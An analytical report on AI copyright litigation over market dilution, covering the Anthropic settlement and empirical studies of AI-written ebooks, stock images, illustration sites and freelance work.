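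OpenAI (2026) followed the same order in its motion against the book authors. It argued that its use is not substitutive "as a matter of law", then that dilution is "not legally cognizable", before turning to what harm the plaintiffs have suffered. If the judge agrees with the legal argument, he doesn't have to weigh any expert report on competition from AI books. He could also exclude such a report before trial, because expert testimony must fit the question in dispute.

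Chhabria thought that dilution counts as market harm, but he ruled for Meta because he found no usable evidence of it. He and Alsup both upheld the training, but better evidence of dilution could change the outcome of a later case only under Chhabria's approach.

The Justice Department also made a fallback argument that the benefits of training, including uses in journalism, science and national security, "far outweigh any competitive harm", even if such harm counts. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court said that judges may weigh the public benefits of copying against the money the owner is likely to lose. The department estimated neither amount, so a court that relied on this argument would need something like the sales forecast that the department's main legal argument had made unnecessary. The Copyright Office considered much the same benefits, found strong claims on both sides,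 and could not conclude that the benefits changed the balance.

Competition between developers raises a similar factual dispute. The Justice Department said that licensing fees would leave only the largest technology companies able to train models. According to Kang, the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank, said that OpenAI's unlicensed copying is itself a competition problem. Economists could study both claims, but reading the statute won't settle them.

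Deciding the law first saves money and spares the court a dispute between experts over a market that changes every few months. But if an appeals court later holds that dilution counts, the trial judge will have no findings on the size of the harm, and the early period of AI publishing, when comparison with a market without AI was easiest, will be further in the past. To reduce this risk, a cautious judge could rule on the law and also state what the evidence would have shown if dilution counted. Alsup's rule also ignores the size of the harm, so authors would have no stronger a case than they had in 2025 even if their market had nearly disappeared.

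Most publishers' groups have not relied on dilution alone. The Association of American Publishers' *Brief of Amici Curiae AAP, N/MA, STM, and Authors Guild* (2026), filed in the music publishers' case, claims harm to markets for content that AI output can replace and also to "the valuable market for licensing of AI training materials". It criticised both Alsup and Chhabria for not fully considering the licensing market. The Copyright Alliance also emphasised licensing in its October 2026 brief in the OpenAI cases. This may be good strategy, because signed contracts are easier to prove in court than sales lost to other books, although the circularity objection applies to licensing claims.

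### The $1.5 billion settlement

Alsup's ruling on the pirated library left Anthropic facing a trial on damages. In July 2025 he let the three authors represent other owners of books that Anthropic had taken from two of the pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. In September Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over about 482,000 works, or roughly $3,100 each before lawyers' fees. Authors generally share the money with their publishers.

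Alsup wanted a final list of the works and a clearer claims process before he approved the deal. He gave preliminary approval on 25 September 2025, which allowed the lawyers to notify authors, who could then object or leave the class. The agreement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files and gave it no licence for future training. The authors gave up their claims over past copying of the listed books but kept any claims about what Claude's models produce. By settling, they also gave up the chance to ask an appeals court to review the schoolchildren passage.

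The payment per book reflects the law of statutory damages more than any estimate of what AI cost each author. A copyright owner who registered the work in time can choose a sum set by statute instead of proving an actual loss. The usual range is $750 to $30,000 per work, and a jury can award up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The settlement covered only books registered in time, because only their owners could make that choice.

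| Basis | Per work | For 482,000 works |
|---|---|---|
| One copy at an invented price of $15 | $15 | $7 million |
| Ordinary statutory minimum | $750 | $362 million |
| Settlement | about $3,100 | $1.5 billion |
| Statutory maximum for wilful infringement | $150,000 | $72 billion |

Anthropic paid about four times the ordinary minimum for statutory damages and about 2 percent of the maximum. One would expect that from a company that had already lost the fair use ruling on the library, did not know what a jury would award, and could not have survived paying the maximum. If the authors had instead sought damages for sales lost to the downloads, they might have recovered the price of one copy of each book, or of a few copies if Anthropic had downloaded it several times.

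How the settlement divides the money also shows that the payments have little to do with sales. A bestseller and a book that sells 40 copies a year bring the same amount. A book that Anthropic pirated but never used for training qualifies for payment, although it can't have improved Claude's writing. A novel that Anthropic bought, scanned and trained on, without ever pirating it, brings its author nothing, even if AI-written novels have taken half her readers.

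## AI-written books on Amazon: two studies of the same market

Judge Chhabria wrote that almost any usable evidence of dilution would have sent the fourth factor to trial in *Kadrey*. Two research teams have since published such evidence from Amazon ebooks, but their conclusions seem to conflict. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, concluded that AI-written books had made readers slightly better off and had not displaced established authors. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, concluded that human-written novels were earning less as AI novels multiplied.

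Imke Reimers is the economist who analysed Amazon rankings for the Internet Archive. Jane Ginsburg of Columbia Law School co-wrote the other paper, which became the subject of a court order in the OpenAI cases. That paper addressed Chhabria's question of how far competition from AI books reduces sales of human-written ones.

### Three times as many books

Reimers and Waldfogel used Amazon's search page to count new English-language ebooks each month in 30 categories. Releases held steady at about 100,000 a month from 2020 to mid-2022 and passed 300,000 in late 2025. From the busiest month of 2022 to the busiest month of 2025, releases grew 9.1-fold in travel, 5.3-fold in self-help and 3.1-fold in romance, but only 1.3-fold in literature and fiction.

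They then ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, and counted a book as AI if the detector found any AI text in the preview. It found almost none in books from 2020 to 2022, which suggests that it rarely mistakes human writing for AI, since very few books from those years can contain AI text.

| Year | New ebooks | Share with detected AI | AI books | Human-written books |
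|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.29 million | about 0 | about 0 | 1.29 million |
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23% | 0.41 million | 1.35 million |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 34% | 0.62 million | 1.22 million |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 53% | 1.62 million | 1.45 million |

Most of the AI books had few readers. Amazon doesn't publish sales, so Reimers and Waldfogel used the number of customer ratings as a stand-in and adjusted it for how long each book had been on sale. AI books drew 61 percent fewer ratings than human-written books of the same category and month. Much of that gap arises because authors whose earlier books did poorly were more likely to use AI. Among books by the same author, the AI ones drew about 35 percent fewer ratings in 2023 and 29 percent fewer in 2025.

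To study displacement, the researchers collected every ebook in eight narrow categories, such as fantasy, sports biography and mysteries with women sleuths, and followed the authors who published their first book between 2010 and 2022. These authors' output was stable until mid-2023 and rose from 2024.

### What the extra books are worth to readers

Reimers and Waldfogel estimated the gain to readers as consumer surplus, the value buyers get from a product beyond what they pay for it. They used a logit model, which estimates how much people like each product from how many choose it.

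In the simplest version, each book has a score, written δ, for its average appeal at its price. The model turns the score into a weight, e^δ, and readers choose books in proportion to their weights. Buying none of them is also an option, with a score of zero and so a weight of 1. The value of the whole selection to readers is proportional to

ln(1 + Σe^δ)

The formula adds up the weights of all the books, adds 1 for the option of not buying, and takes the logarithm. A popular book adds a lot to the total and a book that nobody wants adds almost nothing, so a million worthless books leave readers no better off. The model leaves out the time people spend sorting through these books, so they leave readers no worse off either.

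Suppose ten human-written books each have a weight of 0.02. The weights add up to 0.2, so the value is ln 1.2, or 0.182. The share of people who buy a book is 0.2 divided by 1.2, or 16.7 percent. Now add ten AI books with a weight of 0.004 each. The value rises 18 percent, to ln 1.24, or 0.215. About 3.2 percent of people buy an AI book, but the share who buy a human-written one falls only slightly, to 16.1 percent. Five-sixths of the AI books' buyers would otherwise have bought nothing.

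That is unrealistic, because somebody who buys an AI romance is probably a romance reader who would have bought another one. The simple model draws an AI book's buyers from every other option in proportion to its popularity, and the most popular option is to buy nothing. A nested logit model deals with this by putting all the books into one group, or nest. It adds a number, σ, between 0 and 1, for how readily readers swap one book for another:

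ln(1 + (Σe^(δ/(1−σ)))^(1−σ))

When σ = 0, this is the simple model. As σ approaches 1, a new book takes nearly all its buyers from other books and adds almost nothing to the total value.

Reimers and Waldfogel calculated the value of each year's releases with and without the AI books. Using a σ of 0.443 from their earlier research on reviews and ratings, they estimated that AI books raised consumer surplus by 0.4 percent in 2023, 3.3 percent in 2024 and 7.2 percent in 2025. They also tried other values of σ.

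The same model implies a loss for human authors, which the paper does not report. The 2025 figures imply that AI books attracted roughly 12 percent of all reading of that year's releases. Assuming new releases are a small part of everything people could have bought, one can then calculate where those readers came from.

| σ | Gain to readers in 2025 | AI-book readers who would otherwise have chosen a human-written 2025 book | Implied loss of readers for those books |
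|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9.8% | about a quarter | 3–4% |
| 0.443 | 7.2% | nearly half | 5–6% |
| 0.75 | 3.2% | about three-quarters | 9–10% |

So a 7 percent gain for readers is compatible with a loss of 5 or 6 percent for authors, and a smaller gain for readers would mean a larger loss for authors. The loss to human authors as a whole may be larger still, because "buying nothing" in this model includes buying an older book, such as a novel from 2019. Some of the readers whom AI books seem to have brought into the market might otherwise have bought older human-written books.

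The earlier version of the paper compared books from before and after the arrival of language models, according to *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary by NBER, the research organisation that issued the paper. Readers would have lost 13 percent of their surplus if average quality had fallen and the number of books had stayed the same. With the actual increase in releases, they gained about 5 percent. This comparison treats every change in the market after 2022 as an effect of AI. The May revision estimates only what the AI books themselves added, which is a better approach, though the result depends on the detector.

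In *The Economics of Book Slop*, a podcast discussion of the first version, Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin objected to using ratings to measure sales. Fradkin, who disclosed that he works for Amazon, said that platforms keep changing how they ask for ratings, so the number of ratings per sale changes too. He also thought that a category might attract more books and more ratings because it was in fashion. The revision partly answers these objections by adding AI detection, which Fradkin had asked for, and finding that AI books also have worse sales ranks. But the correlation between ratings and sales that the economists report, about 0.6 at seven months after publication, comes from ebooks published by early 2020, so it cannot show whether readers of AI books leave ratings at the same rate.

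### What the books earned

Chakrabarty and colleagues studied money instead of ratings, in a narrower market. They started with self-published genre fiction released from January 2023 to March 2026, dropped titles that had never ranked among Amazon's top 1.5 million, and drew a random sample by genre and release date. They got the full text by asking authors for files, borrowing from online libraries and buying copies. One of the five largest publishers gave them daily sales and price data.

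Their final sample had 14,419 books. They ran each one through Pangram chapter by chapter and sorted the books by the share of passages it flagged.

| Group | Share of titles | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI text | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Light AI text (up to 25%) | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Substantial AI text (over 25%) | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

Books with substantial AI text sell worse than average, but their sales are not negligible. The best seller among them sold 80,431 copies in a year and brought in $643,000. Other producers rely on publishing many titles. Krass's *AI-Assisted Writing* describes Coral Hart, who published 200 AI-written romances under 21 pen names in a year and reportedly sold about 50,000 copies, or 250 per title. Human-written books in the sample from 2025 sold an average of 3,844 copies each around their launch.

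"Revenue" in this study means consumer spending, including Amazon's share, rather than authors' earnings. The data also don't separate ordinary purchases from loans through Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service. A large publisher has an interest in evidence that AI harms books. Its agreement with the researchers bars them from publishing the sales data, so other economists can't easily check the figures.

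### A market that starts empty

The most quoted result is that the number of books with sales in a given quarter grew 19.2-fold between early 2023 and early 2026, while quarterly revenue grew only 8.9-fold. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’* for *Fortune*, presented the gap as a sign that each book was earning less, but it is weak evidence of that because of how the sample was built.

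The sample contains no books released before January 2023, so its first quarter includes only that quarter's releases, while its thirteenth includes three and a quarter years of releases. To illustrate the effect, suppose authors release 100 books every quarter, and each book earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $300 in every later one.

| | First quarter | Thirteenth quarter | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
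| Books on sale | 100 | 1,300 | 13-fold |
| Revenue | $100,000 | $460,000 | 4.6-fold |
| Revenue per book | $1,000 | $354 | down 65% |

If authors publish at a constant rate and every book earns what it always would have, the catalogue still ages, and old books sell less than new ones. In the real data, the total number of released books grew 38.3-fold, but it would have grown 13-fold even if authors had published at a constant rate.

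The same problem affects the figures for AI books' share of quarterly sales, which rose from 0.2 percent in early 2023 to 20.3 percent in the spring of 2026. Readers in 2026 were also buying novels from 2015, which are not in the sample and contain no AI text, so the AI share of everything they bought was smaller. The "top 25" lists are affected too, because Chakrabarty and colleagues ranked only the books in their sample. When a genre had fewer than 25 sampled books in a given week, all of them counted as bestsellers.

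### The launch-window comparison

Chakrabarty and colleagues also measured each book's revenue from advance orders and its first 90 days on sale, so that a book from 2025 had as much time to earn as one from 2023.

| Release year | No AI text | Light AI text | Substantial AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $23,877 | $16,911 | $5,776 |
| 2024 | $24,316 | $20,182 | $11,135 |
| 2025 | $19,739 | $19,218 | $11,576 |

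Human-written books that sold at least one copy earned an average of 17 percent less in 2025 than in 2023. They sold 27 percent fewer copies each, while the average price rose from $4.52 to $5.14. The true fall may be slightly larger, because the data exclude any advance orders placed before January 2023.

This is much better evidence than the quarterly totals, but a fixed window can't correct for changes in the market from year to year. Average revenue rose in all three groups in 2024, although AI books were already multiplying. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute that rise to a general shift in demand or supply, and another such shift could have lowered revenue in 2025.

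The average also doesn't show which books lost the most. The median human-written book earned $6,640 in 2023 and $6,334 in 2025, a fall of under 5 percent. The large losses must therefore be among books that sell well. They are not confined to a few blockbusters, since the average still falls by 16 percent after the researchers cap the most extreme values. This doesn't fit well with the idea that AI mainly crowds out obscure writers.

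Authors can also move between the groups. If some successful novelists began using AI for part of their writing in 2024, their books would leave the "no AI text" group, lowering its average and raising those of the other two. The table shows that pattern between 2023 and 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel found that successful authors were less likely than others to use AI, which counts against this explanation, but ruling it out would require revenue figures for the same human authors in both years.

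The best support for dilution comes from comparing genres.

| Genre | Top-25 places held by books with substantial AI text, early 2026 | Change in launch revenue per human-written book, 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mystery, thriller and crime | 33.5% | −37.1% |
| Crime and suspense romance | 24.3% | −35.3% |
| General and contemporary fiction | 21.8% | −37.6% |
| Speculative and adventure romance | 20.3% | −36.0% |
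| General romance | 15.7% | −8.2% |
| Science fiction, adventure and dystopian | 15.7% | −4.2% |
| Sports romance | 12.6% | −19.4% |
| Fantasy, supernatural and horror | 5.8% | +35.2% |

Human-written books lost revenue in seven of the eight genres. The loss was 35 to 38 percent in the four genres where AI books held at least a fifth of the top places. In the eighth genre, where AI books were least successful, human-written books earned more than before. Chakrabarty and colleagues reasonably argue that a market-wide slump would not produce this pattern.

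However, both columns measure sales. If readers lost interest in human-written mysteries for some other reason, AI mysteries would rise into the top places without having caused the decline. Fantasy may have boomed for unrelated reasons. With only eight genres, a passing fashion in one of them can change the result considerably. A stronger test would use something that made AI novels easier to produce in one genre than in another but was unrelated to demand.

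### Why the results seem to conflict

The finding that established authors were not displaced is based on how many books they release, while the finding of dilution is based on what each book earns. Suppose a novelist released two books in 2022 and earned $20,000 from each, then released three in 2025 and earned $16,000 from each. Her output rose by 50 percent, so by the first measure she was not displaced. Her revenue per book fell by 20 percent, so by the second she suffered dilution. Her total income rose by 20 percent, less than her output did. She may be writing more because each book now earns less.

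The studies disagree more directly about the popularity of human-written books. Reimers and Waldfogel found that it stayed roughly constant after 2022, while Chakrabarty and colleagues found the 17 percent drop in revenue. The difference is probably due in part to how each team averaged. Reimers and Waldfogel averaged the logarithm of each book's ratings, which gives a modest seller as much weight as a bestseller and so describes the typical book. The typical human-written novel in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample lost under 5 percent of its revenue, which would be hard to see in a chart of ratings.

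The samples also differ greatly. The economists covered all 30 categories of ebook, including cookbooks, law books, traditionally published novels and books that almost nobody bought. The other team covered only self-published fiction with some sales. AI could plausibly have hurt thriller writers on Kindle while leaving the average ebook author about as well off as before.

Copyright law is concerned more with authors' losses than with readers' gains. A judge can weigh public benefit, as the Supreme Court did in *Google v. Oracle*, and the 7 percent gain to readers might then help a developer. But it would be odd to treat that gain as evidence that authors were unharmed, because it was estimated with a model that assumes AI books took some of their readers.

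### What AI detectors miss

Both studies depend on Pangram, and how each team used it affects the results. The economists will have missed some AI books because they scanned 1,000-word previews, which usually come from a book's opening, the part an author is likely to have polished most carefully. Chakrabarty and colleagues scanned full texts, which avoids this problem but requires a cut-off for how much AI text a book can contain before it counts as AI-written. Counting every book with more than 10 percent AI text would have raised the AI share of sales from 12.1 to 16.1 percent, and a 50 percent cut-off would have lowered it to 7.9 percent.

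Pangram's own tests found a false-alarm rate of 0.04 percent per passage. But a novel contains many passages, and a single flag takes it out of the "no AI text" group. If each novel had 300 passages, that rate would put about 11 percent of wholly human novels in the "light AI text" group. The actual rate appears to be lower, because books in that group had only 4.2 percent of sales in the first quarter of 2023, when few novels can have contained any AI text. Three years later, they had 19 percent.

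Missed AI text is the bigger worry. The company reports missing 0.14 percent of AI texts in its tests. But *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia 2026) cites research on literary prose in which leading detectors caught 97 percent of what a model wrote from ordinary prompts, but only 3 percent of what it wrote after being fine-tuned (trained further) on one author's books. Dibia thinks it plausible that commercial AI books are closer to the fine-tuned kind. That seems doubtful for someone who produces 200 romances a year with a chatbot, but it may well be true of the most careful producers, whose books are the most likely to sell.

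Chakrabarty and colleagues calculated how many undetected AI books it would take to explain the fall in revenue among books classified as human-written. Undetected books would have to make up 33.6 percent of that group if they earned as much as detected ones, or 17.3 percent if they earned nothing. Both figures are far above the company's error rate, though not obviously above the rate expected if fine-tuning were common. The calculation also assumes that undetected AI books earn less than human ones. If the better AI books escape detection and earn more than human ones, they raise the group's average, and human authors' revenue fell by more than the measured amount.

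Readers can't reliably identify AI-written text. In experiments that Dibia cites, people identified AI-written self-descriptions correctly 50 to 52 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. In his own study of 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers, only 4.4 percent of the reviews accused the book of being AI-written, and the accused books ranked no worse than the others. Amazon requires self-publishing authors to tell it about AI-generated text but doesn't tell buyers. If it did, fewer readers might choose AI books, and the losses to human authors might shrink without any change in how developers train their models.

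### The lost-sales formula with real numbers

The formula drawn from Chhabria's reasoning multiplies four terms: AI copies sold, the diversion ratio, the plaintiff's share of the diverted sales, and the share of AI sales that depend on copyrighted training. The two studies contain a good deal of information about the first term but almost none about the last.

Books with substantial AI text accounted for about 12 percent of launch sales in the sample over the whole period, and about 20 percent of all the sample's sales by spring 2026. Neither team identified which company's model wrote them, so the figures don't show whether Llama in particular is filling the market, which was Chhabria's question.

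Nobody has measured the diversion ratio for AI books. The nested logit model implies a figure of nearly half, but it uses a σ estimated before AI books existed. The other study's data allow a rough check. For every 100 titles released in 2025 that sold at all, 53 had no AI text, and each of these sold 1,438 fewer copies than the 2023 average, or about 77,000 fewer in total. The 29 titles with substantial AI text sold about 70,000 copies, judging by their share of revenue.

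If AI books had caused the whole fall, each AI copy would have had to replace more than one human-written copy. This is possible if AI books from earlier years were also taking sales, or if AI titles that nobody buys still hide human-written ones in search results. Tuhin Chakrabarty told Rogelberg that a little-known author's book might no longer appear among Amazon's related titles. But such a high replacement rate is hard to believe, so something besides AI probably contributed. If each AI copy replaced nearly half a human-written copy, AI books would explain about two-fifths of the fall.

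**The plaintiff's share.** Judging by the genre figures, a self-published thriller writer seems to be at much greater risk of losing sales to AI books than a fantasy writer. But neither team traced the lost sales of particular human-written books to AI books.

**The share that depends on copyrighted training.** There is no direct evidence of this share. The economists compared the market with one without AI books, and the other team compared 2025 with 2023. Neither could observe a market in which developers had trained their models only on text they were free to use.

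Chakrabarty and colleagues did test something related by looking for rare expressions, meaning runs of at least five words that appear in no more than five volumes in Google Books and nowhere in a large snapshot of the web. An example is "The question circled his mind like a vulture". Such expressions covered 41.6 percent of the words in the 200 top-earning books with substantial AI text, against 37.2 percent in the top human-written ones. AI books that earned more also tended to contain more of these expressions. The researchers found no such link for human-written books, although the difference between the two trends is not quite statistically significant.

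They say this doesn't show copying from any particular book. It also does little to show how much the sales depend on training on copyrighted works. Human authors of self-published bestsellers use nearly as many of these expressions, while winners and nominees for literary prizes use about half as many (19.1 percent), so the measure may partly reflect how conventional the writing is. Google Books also includes many old books that are out of copyright.

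In spring 2026, about 20 of every 100 copies sold in the sample were AI books. The table shows how many sales other authors would have lost because of the copying, at different values of the two unknown terms.

| Diversion ratio | A tenth of AI sales depend on copyrighted training | Four-fifths depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.6% | 4.8% |
| 0.75 | 1.8% | 13.0% |

A 13 percent loss would be serious for most authors, and a court might well call it substantial, while a 0.6 percent loss would be too small to notice. Real data on sales of AI-written books have narrowed the range of plausible estimates, but the largest remaining uncertainty is still the technical question Chhabria raised in 2025.

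### The judge's forecasts

The two studies allow a partial check of Chhabria's forecasts about different kinds of book.

| Forecast in *Kadrey* | Evidence from Amazon | How it looks now |
|---|---|---|
| Romance and spy novels could lose substantially | Launch revenue per human-written book fell 37% in mystery and thrillers, and 8% to 36% in four kinds of romance | Supported, though the cause is uncertain |
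| AI books could crowd out new and lesser-known authors | The median human-written book lost under 5%. Nobody tracked human debuts separately | Unclear |
| Famous novelists would be little affected | Growth in releases had no detectable effect on the popularity of the top 200 new books in a category each month | Weakly supported |
| Gardening and similar guides would lose heavily | Releases of travel and self-help books grew more than fivefold, but nobody measured lost sales | Untested |
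| The effect on memoirs is unclear | Releases of biographies and memoirs grew 3.5-fold | Still unclear |

He was probably right about thrillers. He oversimplified by treating romance as a single group, since the largest romance category was barely harmed while crime romances lost over a third of their revenue per book. The evidence for the forecast about famous novelists is indirect. If AI had been producing books that could rival the most popular new releases, the top books in the fast-growing categories should have become more popular, and they did not. That evidence is also becoming outdated, because the gap between AI and human-written books was narrowing every year.

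The evidence on gardening books only hints at how many are written by AI. Four of the ten bestselling gardening titles that Dibia examined were accused of being AI-written, including a guide whose author apparently could not be traced and a Martha Stewart handbook that a reviewer thought read like a series of web searches. These books sold well enough to make the list, but nobody has counted the sales that other gardening writers lost to them.

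This evidence would not have helped the thirteen authors in *Kadrey* very much. The strongest evidence of loss concerns self-published novels, and most of the thirteen were well known and had established publishers. A better plaintiff would be a self-published thriller writer who had steady sales before 2023, whose books were in a developer's training data, and who has not used AI herself.

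## Images, commissions and freelance work

AI novels on Amazon compete with human-written ones collectively, which makes it hard to trace one author's lost sales to them. Pictures, however, are often sold one at a time, so economists can look for substitution in individual transactions. For example, a magazine that needs a photograph of a woman filling up her car either licenses one from a photographer or gets one from an image generator.

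Artists may get fewer orders, receive lower prices for the same orders, or leave the market. These effects are different from a change in what people buy. For example, a blogger who used to publish without illustrations and now uses AI-generated ones has enlarged the market without taking a sale from any artist.

Lost commissions are hard to count as market harm under copyright law. The fourth fair use factor concerns the market for the copyrighted work, and a commission pays for a work that does not exist yet. If a client accepts an AI poster instead of hiring an illustrator, the illustrator hasn't lost a sale of any drawing that the developer copied. A judge could accept market dilution for books and still treat lost commissions as lost employment, which copyright doesn't protect against. The illustrator's best answer is probably that her old drawings attract new clients, so they lose value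 when those clients go elsewhere. Stock photographs fit the statute better, because each is an existing work that its owner offers for licence.

### A stock-image site that admitted AI

In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied one of the largest sites for stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses license for articles and advertisements. In December 2022 the site announced that sellers could offer AI-generated images if they labelled them, and the policy took effect six months later. For legal reasons, the site did not allow AI-generated images featuring real brands. The researchers treated each search keyword as a small market and compared about 1,445 ordinary keywords, such as "tennis ball", with a comparison group of 395 branded ones, such as "Starbucks", before and after the change.

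The site charges the same for every image, so harm could appear as lost sales or artists leaving, but not as lower prices. Goldberg presented newer estimates in May 2026, according to the Ryan Institute's *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026).

| Estimated effect of admitting AI images | 2025 paper | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| All images uploaded | +119% | +136% |
| Human-made images uploaded | −20% | −15% |
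| All active artists | +89% | +47% |
| Active artists working without AI | −22% | −29% |
| All sales | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of human-made images | −32% | −28% |

(The 2025 sales figures are conversions of the paper's logarithmic estimates. Its introduction gives 39 percent for all sales.)

Human artists sold roughly 30 percent fewer images than they would have if the site had kept AI images out, although the site as a whole sold many more. This is much better evidence of displacement than the Amazon studies, because sellers had to label AI images, prices stayed fixed, and the comparison markets banned AI images.

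In the 2025 figures, a little more than half of the fall in human sales came from artists uploading fewer pictures rather than from buyers switching, and the rest came from each picture being less likely to sell. The lower chance of a sale is the clearer evidence that buyers switched to AI images. A decline in quality can't easily explain it, because Goldberg and Lam found that the quality of human-made uploads rose slightly, as measured by a model that predicts which images sell.

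In the six months after the announcement, when few AI images were on sale, the number of artists working without AI had already fallen by about 16 percent, roughly three-quarters of the eventual decline. Some artists may have left because they expected to lose sales, and others in protest. Or buyers may have begun making their own pictures with the image generators released that year, which would have hurt sellers whatever the site did. Goldberg and Lam think this last explanation unlikely, since buyers pay the site partly for reputable sourcing and clear copyright.

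The comparison group has weaknesses too. Before the change, 82 percent of new branded images sold, compared with 24 percent of the others, so the two kinds of market were not very alike. If photographers switched from unbranded subjects, such as tennis balls, to branded ones, such as Starbucks, to escape the competition, they would have raised output in the comparison group and made the estimated loss elsewhere too large. The researchers tried other ways of matching markets and got broadly similar results.

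Goldberg and Lam do not report a diversion ratio, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose that human artists would have sold 100 images without AI. On the 2026 estimates, they sold 72 and AI images sold 110, so each AI sale displaced about a quarter of a human one. The 2025 estimates imply about two-fifths. The researchers could see whether an image had sold but not when, so the 2025 paper also includes a calculation that spreads sales over later months instead of assigning them all to the first. In that calculation, total sales rise by only 13 percent and each AI sale displaces nearly three-quarters of a human one. These ratios are approximate because they are averages over many small markets and attribute the whole human loss to AI sales. The estimated human loss stays between 28 and 34 percent throughout, so the uncertainty is mainly about how much the market grew.

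Human artists' sales fell less in the smaller markets (about 23 percent) than in the larger ones (about 38 percent), although AI production grew fastest in niche subjects, which Goldberg and Lam warn are especially at risk. Fewer human artists left markets for pictures of people, perhaps because the site requires a signed release from anyone whose likeness appears.

### Illustrators and comic artists

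Many illustrators post work online for free to build an audience, then earn money from subscriptions and paid requests rather than from selling finished pictures through a catalogue. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) studies this kind of market on Pixiv, a Japanese site for art in the style of anime and manga (Japanese animation and comics) with more than 100 million registered users.

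Kim and colleagues built their study around the launch of an image generator by NovelAI, an American company, on 3 October 2022. The generator drew convincing anime characters but could not keep a character's hair or clothes the same from one picture to the next, which made it unsuitable for comics but hardly mattered for single illustrations. A month later, about 22 percent of new illustrations on Pixiv and 4 percent of new comics were made by AI. The study therefore compared some 675,000 illustrators who were already on the site with 60,000 comic artists. Fewer than one in 200 artists in either group had switched mainly to AI.

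Illustrators uploaded 10.1 percent fewer works than they would have if they had followed the comic artists' trend. The drop was 14.3 percent among those who linked to commercial pages, where fans can pay, and about 15 percent among the most productive 1 percent. The less productive half uploaded 7 percent more, possibly because AI helped them with sketches. The 14.3 percent figure compares commercial illustrators with commercial comic artists, whose uploads rose by about 12 percent relative to other comic artists, so part of the gap comes from that rise.

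Kim and colleagues also counted bookmarks, which Pixiv users add to save pictures. Bookmarks per illustration fell by 28 to 32 percent relative to comics, and they fell more for fan art of franchises that attracted more AI pictures. Their estimates imply that where monthly AI uploads reached half of the franchise's earlier total, bookmarks fell about 45 percent further than where there were no AI uploads. This pattern was much weaker for uploads.

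Kim and colleagues measured artists' loss of attention, not income. An illustrator with fewer bookmarks will probably attract fewer subscribers and requests, but they had no data on either. The comparison may also count some losses twice, since a user who tires of AI illustrations and bookmarks comics instead lowers the count for illustrations and raises the count for comics.

Uploads are a worse measure of harm, because artists may post less for reasons unrelated to demand. Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, studied the art site DeviantArt, which launched its own image generator in November 2022 and put members' works into training data by default. Digital artists who didn't use AI then published 21 percent fewer works relative to the trend among craft artists. Those who also used Instagram cut back only on DeviantArt, which suggests they were keeping their work away from AI developers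 rather than responding to a collapse in demand. That may be a real loss to the public, but a court could not count it as lost sales.

Later work by Kim and colleagues suggests that 21 percent was also too high for artists in general, since Lin studied prominent ones. Prominent artists may be the right group to study for a copyright case, though, because hobbyists have little income to lose.

### Orders, prices and pay

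*The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) is an early study of actual orders on a leading Chinese site where clients commission art. After somebody leaked NovelAI's model, making it almost free to run, average prices on the site fell, but the number of orders and total revenue rose.

A rise in a whole platform's revenue doesn't show that AI helped artists, though a developer could cite it as evidence. Suppose 100 clients once paid $200 each for a drawing. Now 60 pay $180 each for one made by hand, and 400 others pay $30 each for an AI picture that somebody has touched up. Orders have more than quadrupled and revenue has risen from $20,000 to $22,800, but the illustrators who draw by hand have lost almost half their income. Goldberg and Lam could separate human from AI work, and they found that the market grew while human sales shrank.

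Studies of general freelance sites mostly measure job postings, contracts or pay. Early studies compared work before and after chatbots arrived. According to Goldberg and Lam, these studies found the largest effects in writing and coding jobs that are easy to automate. The Upwork estimate that Spulber borrowed in *Kadrey* dates from that period, so it measures the effect of much weaker models than those of 2026.

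Figures on freelance job postings are good evidence about freelancers' livelihoods but less useful for deciding fair use. A client who asks a chatbot for a product description no longer hires a copywriter. But the copywriter was selling her time, and the client would often have owned the resulting text. A fall in job postings therefore doesn't show that any work she owns has lost value.

Surveys collect direct reports of lost commissions but can't establish why the work disappeared. In January 2026 the Association of Photographers in Britain reported that 58 percent of respondents had lost commissions to AI, at an average of about £35,000 a year each, according to cizucu (2026), a photography site. The same survey recorded a slight rise in average income, which is possible if photographers found other work or raised their fees. But photographers rarely learn why a client didn't hire them,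 and those who have read a lot about AI may blame it for a normal drop in work.

Japanese surveys have similar limits. More than half of the 24,991 respondents to one survey were illustrators, and many said that clients now expected faster work for less money, according to IntelliNews' *Japanese artist earnings drop as generative AI rises*. Some clients had cancelled commissions. A Japan Freelance League survey found that 12 percent of freelancers had lost income, including 2.7 percent who had lost at least half, according to Unseen Japan. Neither survey had a comparison group. They are most useful for helping economists decide what to look for, which in Japan seems to include lower fees and tighter deadlines as well as lost orders.

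### What a release date can measure

Most of these studies depend on the date when an AI tool launched or leaked. Artists did not choose when NovelAI would launch, and few could have prepared for it, so a sudden gap between illustrators and comic artists afterwards is unlikely to reflect their own plans. A leak is even better evidence, because the company did not choose the date either. A launch also affects some kinds of work more than others, so the less affected work can serve as a comparison group. Without such a date, an economist who sees that artists use AI more in declining genres can't tell whether AI caused the decline.

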